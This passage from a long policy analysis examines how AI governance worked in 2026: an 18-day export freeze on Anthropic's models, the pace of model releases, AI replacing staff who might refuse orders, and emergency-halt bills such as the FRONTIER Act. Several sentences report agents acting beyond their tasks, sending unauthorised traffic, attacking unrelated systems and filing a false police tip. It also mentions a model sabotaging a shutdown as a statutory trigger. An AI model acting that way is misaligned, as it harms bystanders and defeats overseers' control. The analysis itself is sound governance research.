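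Neither had been used this way before. Earlier rules had controlled a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but this letter applied to the model itself. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department did not yet have this power.

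Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian employees, sued on June 23, arguing that every day without Fable threatened its survival. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case by July 7, after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic did not sue over the letter, and during the talks it thanked the administration for working on a solution.

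Posner and Vermeule would expect judges to defer in such a case, but the freeze lasted 18 days and no judge had to rule on it. In the company's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge took about three weeks from the formal designation to suspend the measures she was reviewing. A short emergency order can therefore end before a court reviews it, even if the courts are willing to overturn it. The governors' pandemic orders were easier to challenge partly because they lasted for months.

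Congress also got involved too late. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require such a review. S&P Global (2026) reported that members of both parties criticised his agency's approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone. Kessler told another member that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary framework in the June executive order.

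### Who decided, and would others have done the same?

About half a dozen senior officials took part in the calls with Amodei, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. Kessler and several White House aides joined some of the calls. Cai and Haslett do not list Trump as a participant. He may still have approved the letter beforehand, and Lutnick is unlikely to have sent it if he expected the president to object. But the known events differ greatly from the cancelled signing three weeks earlier, when Trump overruled several of the same people.

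Jassy's call probably passes Greenstein's action test for the timing of the shutdown, because without it officials would have had no particular reason to shut Fable down that Friday. The call is less likely to have determined whether the government would ever impose controls, since the NSA already wanted them. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Anyone defending an agency's decision would say that, but Kessler's account fits what others reported about the NSA.

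The person test is harder to apply. Another administration might also have restricted the model after the same warning from the NSA. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, accepts this. But the government's relations with Anthropic were already bad, and officials who trusted the company might have accepted a promise to fix the problem within days. Sacks denied that the restriction was linked to the Pentagon dispute. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later gives his denial some support. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and did not approve a general launch until July 8, although Altman was on much better terms with the administration. However, OpenAI never received a letter, and it could learn from what had happened to Anthropic.

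The choice to ban foreigners seems to have depended more on the officials involved. The ban suited the risk poorly, because criminals at home could misuse the model too, and it shut out the American companies that were using Mythos to repair their systems. Officials seem to have chosen it because it was the strongest power they could exercise in an afternoon. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), blamed a lack of preparation, saying the administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. If he is right, earlier choices by a few people left the government with only crude options in June.

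### Who gained influence and who lost it

| Body | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Large gain | It issued and lifted the controls, and now manages reviews of new models |
| Treasury | Gain | Bessent received Amazon's warning and helped to lead the response |
| Intelligence agencies | Gain | Officials relied on the NSA's judgement, and the director of national intelligence later became AI czar |
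| National Cyber Director | Mixed | Cairncross joined the calls, but Bessent's allies thought he lacked urgency |
| State and Energy departments | Loss | The letter bypassed the review they take part in for export licences |
| Anthropic | Loss | It could no longer decide alone who might use its best models |

Bessent's gain in influence was the most personal. His department does not oversee AI testing, but bankers and executives trusted him, and one source told Axios that people saw him as more reasonable than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Influence based on personal trust is hard to pass on to a successor. In September Bessent was under consideration for AI czar, according to *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), but by early October the post had gone to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

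The power Commerce gained has become more institutional. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department's staff had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. The government had also finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The procedure could therefore outlast Lutnick, though companies and courts would find it easier to hold his successor to it if it were public.

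Anthropic still had some power. Only its engineers could change the model's safeguards, so the government needed their cooperation to end the freeze on acceptable terms. This is the sideways movement that 't Hart and colleagues describe, and it would be stronger in an emergency where a company had to stop a model already out of control.

### What tabletop exercises add

Researchers also rehearse AI emergencies in tabletop exercises, in which participants play presidents, officials and company executives responding to invented events. In one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. Its organisers reported in 2024 on 43 games, in which unexpected crises could sharply change the course of play and players had trouble making international agreements last. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, drew on about 25 exercises.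 In the story, a small committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against them.

That committee resembles the calls of June 12, except that Anthropic had no vote. But a story based on exercises doesn't measure who takes charge, and the organisers' observations from 43 games don't isolate the effect of any one player or rule. The people who design a game also choose its roles, and few would have thought to include the head of a cloud computing company or a lawyer who specialises in export licences. Players risk neither their jobs nor their companies' money, and they have no history with the person playing the president, although personal trust mattered a great deal in 2026.

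Exercises are much better at finding practical problems. If officials had rehearsed a ban on foreign users with engineers from an AI company, they would have learned in minutes that the company could not check nationalities and would have to shut down worldwide. Organisers could also run the same scenario repeatedly, changing either the person who plays the president or the rules, to estimate roughly how much each matters. They would need many runs, and the results would still apply only to people playing roles.

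### When a crisis favours a leader or an agency

The events of 2026 suggest that a crisis strengthens whoever already has the power to act. Lutnick could restrict a model by signing a letter, so alarm about Fable was enough to produce a decision in a day. Wiles and Bessent could not create the industry standards body proposed that summer on their own. They needed Trump's agreement, and the alarm among officials wasn't enough to get it. One senior official had called Mythos a "red flashing light", and the Hindustan Times article that quoted the official described round-the-clock calls inside the administration.

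A crisis is therefore likely to give a leader the most extra discretion when the leader personally has the necessary power, nobody has prepared a procedure, and the choice is simple enough to make by phone. Agencies are likely to gain influence when the evidence is technical or secret and a statute already lets them act. These conditions can overlap. For example, a president might order a strike on a data centre within an hour while relying entirely on an intelligence agency's account of what was inside.

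It is hard to tell from one episode whether the president or an agency holds the crisis powers, because the president can fire the cabinet secretary who runs the agency. Records of when Trump learned of the June letter, and whether he approved it, would help. A case in which the agencies and the president disagreed would be more useful. If Commerce's testers found a model too dangerous to release and Trump cleared it anyway after a call from its developer, the crisis powers would be his in practice.

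The department's reviews could provide evidence from more routine decisions. Researchers would need the test results, approval date and conditions for each model. If companies with similar results waited about as long whether or not they were on good terms with the president, the agency would be deciding, but if the companies he favoured were regularly approved faster, it would be carrying out his preferences. Clayton's task force has 120 days to finish, and Curi reports that it may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Researchers could then make these comparisons only if each agency kept and released the same records.

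## Does rapid AI progress favour leaders over institutions?

Rapid AI progress might shift power towards presidents and chief executives even in years without an emergency like the one in June 2026, when officials shut down Anthropic's best models in an afternoon. New models may arrive faster than agencies and legislatures can respond, and a company's executives see those models before almost anyone else. AI may also come to do work that leaders now depend on people to do, and people can refuse. But leaders can fall behind too, and agencies can use AI to work faster.

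### How many models arrive during a review

OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models from January 1 to September 22, 2026, or one every 19 days, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The average gap in 2023 was 73 days. Ten Chinese companies released at least another 28 flagships in the same period of 2026.

Many AI model releases were repackaged versions of earlier flagships, often at a new price, as journalist Mark Sullivan pointed out in reporting that appears in Arabic in Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). The time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year.

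The release dates of Anthropic's Opus models support Sullivan. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and Opus 4.7 on April 16, according to Jordamøn's *The February Model Blitz* (2026) and *The AI Landscape* (2026). The next three versions followed on May 28, July 24 and September 22. The gaps are 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, so they are not clearly shrinking. OpenAI's biggest steps are further apart. GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was the first model the company had retrained from scratch since GPT-4.5, about 14 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out 133 days after GPT-5.5.

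The table shows how many models would arrive during each of five procedures, calculated by dividing the procedure's length by the average gap between models in 2026. The one-year length for an agency rule is an assumption, and it is optimistic if companies dispute the rule.

| Procedure | Days | Flagships from the two companies | New versions of Opus | Steps like GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
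| Early access under the June 2026 order, at most | 30 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Early access under the May draft, at most | 90 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| A US agency rule | 365 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| EU AI Act, from becoming law to enforcement against makers of general-purpose models | 731 | 39 | 13 | 5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the same enforcement | 1,929 | 102 | 34 | 15 |

The former OpenAI safety leader David Robinson said in the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". Releases do come weeks apart, but if only the largest advances count as new generations, even a 90-day review would finish before the next one.

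The last two rows overstate the pace of releases European lawmakers faced, because companies released models less often in earlier years. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. By September 2026, seven weeks after the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules, OpenAI and Anthropic had released 44 major models since ChatGPT.

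A review that takes longer than the gap between model releases can still work if the reviewers handle several models at once. With a new flagship model every 19 days and a 90-day review, an office would have nearly five models under review at any time. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether the Commerce Department's testing centre had the resources for that workload. A 30-day limit would reduce the number to one or two, but testers would have a third of the time for each.

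Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A rule that lists dangerous abilities may need revision after every major advance, while a duty to report serious incidents can apply to models that nobody has thought of yet. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers that automatically start stricter controls once a model shows a certain ability. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. The triggers would let a legislature decide once, in advance, instead of after each release. Xavier has not tested the proposal, and somebody would still have to measure the ability and report it promptly.

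### Leaders who cannot keep up

Being able to decide quickly is little use to a leader who doesn't know what to do. On September 4, 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met senior officials to prepare a speech in which AI was to feature heavily. By late September, she and her commissioners still had not reached a final conclusion about whether to tighten regulation, according to The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. A shorter legislative procedure would not have resolved their uncertainty about the downsides of acting.

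Rapid AI progress helps company chief executives more reliably than it helps presidents, because a president's attention is limited. A president might personally settle one or two disputes over AI models a month, but the number of models is growing, so the share that reaches the president will probably fall. Officials handle some of the rest. When nobody in government acts, the company releases its model on the terms it prefers.

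Chief executives can also fall behind. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while it and others investigated tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for. A company that has to stop to find out what its own systems did does not fully control its timetable.

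### What only the companies know

Companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. A model that can do an AI researcher's work helps its owner build the next model sooner, so the company may gain more by using it than by selling access to competitors. A few executives would then make decisions about systems that legislators did not know existed.

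In 2026 companies restricted access to some of their strongest models but did not keep them entirely secret. After Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, Altman dismissed its approach as "fear-based marketing" meant to reserve AI for a few. Jordamøn reported that within two weeks of that remark, OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber in much the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested that model and found that it could complete a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish. The NSA had tested Mythos. Some government bodies therefore knew a good deal that the public did not, although the companies largely chose who got access.

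California now has some rules on internal deployment, where Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance appeared to be absent. Its SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic release about five flagship models between summaries. Existing laws may also reach further than companies assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. A regulator could try that interpretation without waiting for a new law.

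Outsiders still learn a lot from what companies volunteer. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the government was "not optional", according to the Los Angeles Times, but the accord Anthropic signed in September carries no penalties.

Executives know more about their companies' AI models than legislators do, but may still not know enough. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the development work. If testing doesn't speed up as well, executives could still know more than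 everyone else while understanding less about each model.

### When AI replaces people who can refuse

Political theorists have long argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people who carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could weaken this check. A president needs officials to enforce a decision, and a chief executive needs engineers to build a model. If AI could do this work, leaders would need fewer people to agree.

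Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of people could matter. Suppose that an improper order needs n people, that each refuses with probability r, and that one refusal is enough to stop it:

Probability that the order goes through = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 2% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to block an order, an order that needs 200 people has less than a 2% chance of being carried out, while one that needs 20 has a 67% chance. People actually influence one another, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, and leaders can often replace someone who refuses. Still, needing fewer people can make an order more likely to be carried out, even if nobody's character or legal powers change.

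The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence from 2026 supports some of them much better than others.

One premise is that staff can influence leaders. In September a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slowdown. They may have had other reasons, so this is only modest evidence of staff influence. Leaders can also get rid of people who object. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

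Another premise is that AI can do the work. The strongest evidence comes from inside AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February, 12% in May and 26% in August. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a human. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, and people still led most of the work at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of sudden change, published case studies in August titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

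Governments have automated less, with some exceptions. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has cut nearly 40% of its staff and now plans to automate a million hours of work a year, roughly the working time of 500 people. The article also describes how the Pentagon's Maven system lets a handful of operators do target analysis that once took thousands of people. That is direct evidence that a government can involve far fewer people in grave decisions, although it doesn't show that any of the people it no longer needs would have objected.

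The argument also depends on AI obeying orders that a person would refuse, and this premise has the least support. OpenAI's agents have attacked systems unrelated to their task, and Claude has refused work for a government agency. A leader could not safely rely on such systems to carry out orders that staff would resist. But the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude shows that some leaders want AI suppliers to impose fewer limits. More reliable models would also be more useful to these leaders.

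AI refusals would also differ from staff refusals because copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so the 2% in the example would not apply independently to each copy. Thousands of copies might all refuse an unlawful order if the developer trained the model to do so, or all comply if it trained the model to obey one person. The check would then depend on who sets the training rules and who can inspect the resulting model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that developers make AI systems follow the law and that no small group have exclusive access to the most capable ones.

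The remaining premise is that leaders have exclusive access to the best AI, since they gain less if courts, journalists and political opponents have equally good systems. The restricted releases of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber partly support this premise. But in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. An advantage that short might help a leader win a single dispute, but would hardly let them govern without other people's cooperation.

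### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case against expecting sudden disruption from AI. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing new AI methods from developing products and getting them adopted. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures and satisfy its regulators before a better model affects patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and to pass through institutions that can shape them. If they are right, legislatures have much more time to act than the pace of model releases suggests.

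Figures from early 2026 fit this view. In a survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said AI was having no effect on their productivity or employment. Altman himself called AI's spread "surprisingly slow", according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*.

A company can replace its AI model every six weeks and still take ten years to reorganise its work around AI. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reported that a model's use on Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to AI models, has a half-life of about six weeks, and that by September almost 17% of use involved models less than two weeks old. These figures seem to show rapid adoption, but Vercel's customers had already adopted AI and can often switch models by changing a setting.

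In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that slow adoption applies to AI's economic effects but not to misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model. For misuse they rely on society's defences, such as fixing software faster. They also warn against restrictions that bypass normal lawmaking through executive orders or emergency declarations. They think such measures appeal to people partly because the federal government is so slow at ordinary policymaking. On this account, rapid progress shifts power to leaders only when institutions have neglected to prepare.

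Their other main exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something like this breaks the pattern, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the slow-adoption argument most where this exception applies. An AI company that uses a model for its own research doesn't have to find a customer, pass a procurement review or wait for another organisation to change its habits. It invents, develops and adopts the technology itself. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, far faster than the adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe elsewhere in the economy. Mythos also weakened the argument as it applies to hacking, since that single model led officials to demand new controls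 within weeks.

Legislatures can still follow the slower timetable for rules on hiring, medicine and schools, and they have a reasonable chance of writing those rules before most of the effects arrive. They have much less time to write rules on hacking or on AI that builds AI.

Waiting also has some value, because the effects of AI are hard to predict even when its abilities are not. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted very accurately how AI would develop over the following years but was mostly wrong about its effects on society. A leader who acts first on a confident forecast may therefore set policy for a problem that never appears.

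### Whether AI can speed up agencies

Agencies could use AI to read public comments, compare test results and draft rules. Researchers at Forethought, who study the transition to advanced AI, argue in *The AI Adoption Gap* that this would help democratic oversight keep up with more powerful groups. They also warn that hasty adoption could let outsiders exploit government systems and subvert independent decisions.

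The gain in speed is limited because AI can't shorten every part of a procedure. Suppose a rule takes 365 days, of which 120 go on public comment and reviews whose length is fixed. If AI makes the remaining 245 days of staff work five times faster, they shrink to 49, and the whole procedure takes 169 days, which is only about twice as fast. Nine flagships arrive in that time instead of 19, so the gap narrows but doesn't close.

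More capacity also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may give them better-looking justifications for what they already wanted to do. Nick Caputo, the legal scholar whose optimism Broughel criticises, agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

Many agencies also lack people who can judge what they are buying. According to *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that agencies had trouble recruiting specialists to evaluate AI contractors' proposals. Agencies without these specialists may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee.

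An agency that replaces half its civil servants with AI may work faster, but it also has fewer people who might refuse an improper instruction. If the agency's head can change how the AI behaves without anyone else's approval, replacing staff also gives the head more power. Using AI to help existing staff avoids much of this problem, although it saves less money.

### Measurable signs

Researchers could track which way speed is pushing if companies and agencies kept a few more records.

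| Measure | Leaders are gaining if | Institutions are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Days between a model's first use inside its company and its first test by an outside body | The delay grows | Outside testing starts before internal use |
| Length of government reviews compared with the gap between major models | Officials waive reviews to keep up | Reviews finish before the next major model |
| Share of approvals that follow published criteria | Case-by-case approvals grow | Most approvals follow the criteria |
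| Time from a new dangerous ability to a revised rule | It grows, and officials rely on private letters | It falls, or an existing trigger already covers the ability |
| Number of people who must approve a major release or enforcement decision | It falls as AI takes over their work | It stays the same, or outside reviewers take their place |

The pace of releases alone would be a poor measure of AI progress, because a company can double it by selling cheaper versions of the same model. Researchers should count major models separately and use the same definition of a major model every year.

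Refusals are the hardest to observe because a leader who expects a refusal may never give the order. Companies could at least record how many employees objected to a release and whether their objections changed anything. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to 60% and as many people as before could still stop a release, AI labour would have grown without removing this check.

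## What an analyst of AI institutions should assume

Anyone predicting what a new AI law or agency will do has to make assumptions about the people in charge of it. Analysts of institutions often assume that decision-makers have stable preferences, that a government acts as a single body, that officials enforce the rules, and that everyone has time to deliberate. These simplifications are reasonable for a settled subject like road safety, but each often fails in AI policy.

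### When the usual assumptions fail

In Tsebelis's model of veto players, each player has a favourite policy that stays the same during the bargaining. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed an accord asking companies to watch their models for dangerous abilities. His broader aims hardly changed, since he wanted few binding rules and a lead over China throughout. A leader's aims are therefore safer to treat as stable than their position on a particular measure, especially when the measure is new to them.

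Analysts cannot assume a unified government when several offices have different uses for the same technology. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, the economist Scott Wallsten argues that different officials, under different pressures, made the decisions on chip exports, the AI safety institute and the Anthropic dispute. He calls the result "a collection of unrelated decisions". For example, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released it in what the company called a collaboration with the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

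Enforcement is least certain when the regulator doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill on advanced models, relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write three sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the bill, states the weakness in its title. An analyst should look at the office's budget and staff before looking at the maximum fines.

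People can run out of time to deliberate even when they have all the evidence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

### Four questions

Instead of relying on these assumptions, an analyst can ask four questions about any decision:

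1. **How much discretion does the post carry?** The answer is in what the law requires an official to establish before acting, and whether it ever obliges them to act.
2. **How different are its likely holders?** The analyst should name at least two and use what they said or did before the decision.
3. **How durable is the decision?** Its effects may outlast it. The June export controls lasted 18 days, but the Congressional Research Service notes reports that they renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.
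4. **Who can refuse?** This includes anyone who could block the decision or decline to carry it out.

How much the person matters depends on both their discretion and the differences between likely holders of the office, as in Greenstein's person test. If either is close to zero, the person hardly matters. Durability and the power to refuse show how much of the person's effect will remain.

### A federal power to halt training

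Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model. One, a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act suits the four questions well because its text is public and detailed. The bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and its sponsors have been discussing changes, so the details below come from the July version.

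Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as a present or impending risk that one incident will cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute materially, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

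The Secretary's discretion is widest at the start. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, which can come before any technical assessment, and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings. The section never requires the Secretary to act. A licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider the report.

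The people likely to hold these offices could differ a great deal in their views on AI. A president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary, so the president's opinion matters most. Trump's "hoax" remark is near one end of the range. Senator Bernie Sanders is near the other, having proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The next president's views will probably fall between theirs, but could still easily be far from Trump's.

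The power would be durable because repealing it would take another law, but each halt would be temporary, and a new Secretary who disagreed with one could let it expire.

At first, almost nobody outside the department could block a provisional order. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. The company could demand a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the officer who conducts it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. Courts could hear constitutional challenges to the law, but could not otherwise review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A judge could set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that ignored an order would risk fines of up to $10 million a day.

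Anthropic's leaked draft bill gives the courts a much stronger role. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other agency or official could halt a model on their own.

### Two presidents and two levels of review

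Suppose President A takes warnings about AI very seriously and President B doubts most of them. An evaluator reports that a model in training is dangerous. Then:

P(halt) = P(the administration seeks a halt) × P(a judge allows it to begin)

The numbers in this example are invented. If the danger is real, A's administration seeks a halt 95% of the time and B's 30%. If it is a false alarm, A's seeks one 60% of the time and B's 10%. Under the FRONTIER Act's rule, the halt begins without a judge's approval. Under the rule in Anthropic's draft, a judge approves 80% of requests when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't.

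| Warning | Who must agree before the halt begins | President A | President B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | Commerce Secretary only | 95% | 30% |
| Real danger | Secretary and a judge | 76% | 24% |
| False alarm | Commerce Secretary only | 60% | 10% |
| False alarm | Secretary and a judge | 12% | 2% |

Requiring a judge's approval reduces the difference between the presidents from 50 percentage points to 10 for false alarms, but only from 65 to 52 for real dangers. The judge can refuse A's weak requests but cannot make B request anything. Judicial review therefore protects companies from an overactive president much better than it protects the public from an inactive one.

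The 10% figure for B's false alarms may also be too low for some companies. A president who doubts that AI is dangerous might still use the power against a developer in an unrelated dispute with him. The judge would be most valuable in that case, as Anthropic found when it challenged the Pentagon's designation.

### Rules that restrain a good leader too

Critics of Anthropic's draft objected that prior approval slows down a president who is right. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry".

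The objection depends on how harmful missing a real danger is compared with an unjustified halt. Suppose President A's administration receives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are real. Requiring a judge's approval would prevent 432 unjustified halts and 19 justified ones, so the requirement is worthwhile only if missing a real danger is less than about 23 times as harmful as an unjustified halt. An attack that killed thousands of people would be far more than 23 times as harmful as losing a few weeks of training, so the objection is strong for the worst risks.

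This argument is much weaker against a rule that lets officials act first and has a judge review the decision soon afterwards. Suppose a halt began at once but ended after 14 days unless a judge extended it. President A would still halt 95% of the real dangers immediately. A would also halt 60% of the false alarms, but with the same judge, only 12% of false alarms would lead to halts longer than two weeks. The judge would wrongly end some justified halts, though perhaps fewer than before, because officials would have two weeks to gather evidence.

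A 14-day deadline is demanding for a court but not absurd. Anthropic won its first order against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, even without a special deadline. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days seem harder to justify, since they are two and a half times as long as the June shutdown.

Some critics think officials shouldn't have this power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a similar bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. Misuse is a serious risk, but officials already have cruder powers and used one in June. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised letter on those grounds, but an official might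 still use export controls and give a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

### Designs that work whoever holds office

A statute lasts longer than an executive order, but it makes the leader matter less only if it narrows the leader's choices. The export-control statute, for example, left Commerce Secretary Lutnick free to take Anthropic's models offline in an afternoon. Passing a statute is the usual remedy for government by executive order, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* argues for one.

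A detailed statute can go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a given AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer might therefore soon build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Ball suggests regulating companies instead of models, and he prefers competing private overseers, licensed by the government, to a central regulator. Companies that volunteered for oversight would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, but those that most need oversight might not volunteer.

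Congress can also decide in advance which events justify intervention. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan House bill, lists triggers such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have to match their response to the danger, perhaps by restricting access before ordering a shutdown. But the provisions mostly cover behaviour outside structured testing, so they might not have applied to the OpenAI incident that prompted the bill.

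The FRONTIER Act has broad triggers for reporting but a narrow one for halting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. Officials might therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer and still have no power to halt the model. Fixed triggers still leave room for discretion, because somebody has to decide whether the triggering event has happened. They restrain a leader most when an independent body makes that decision and the consequence is automatic. For instance, an evaluator's finding could halt training for 14 days unless the Secretary cancelled the halt in writing. President B could still refuse to act, but would have to sign the refusal.

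Misuse is easier to prove when officials record their reasons, as the Pentagon did in its memo on Anthropic in the California case. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, but not provisional ones, which are the easiest to misuse. It also doesn't require the Secretary to explain why they ignored an evaluator's warning.

Protected terms help officials who might otherwise lose their jobs for refusing. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would therefore be in a weak position to disagree with the Secretary. A fixed term would help, but the US Constitution limits Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing officials who exercise executive power. Judges have much stronger protection, which is a reason to let them decide whether to extend a halt.

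Whether having several bodies that can refuse is safe depends on what they can refuse. Suppose three bodies each independently recognise 70% of real dangers and mistake 10% of safe models for dangerous ones.

| Rule for halting a model | Real dangers halted | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body can halt it | 97% | 27% |
| Two must agree | 78% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |

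A sensible arrangement would let any one of the reviewing bodies impose a short halt but require two to extend it. The bodies would still make some of the same mistakes, because they would all rely on the developer for information. A fourth reviewer with its own access to the model might add more than three that read the same report.

### The proposals in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues are less interested in government powers than in what a company could do immediately, without waiting for a law. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

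- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
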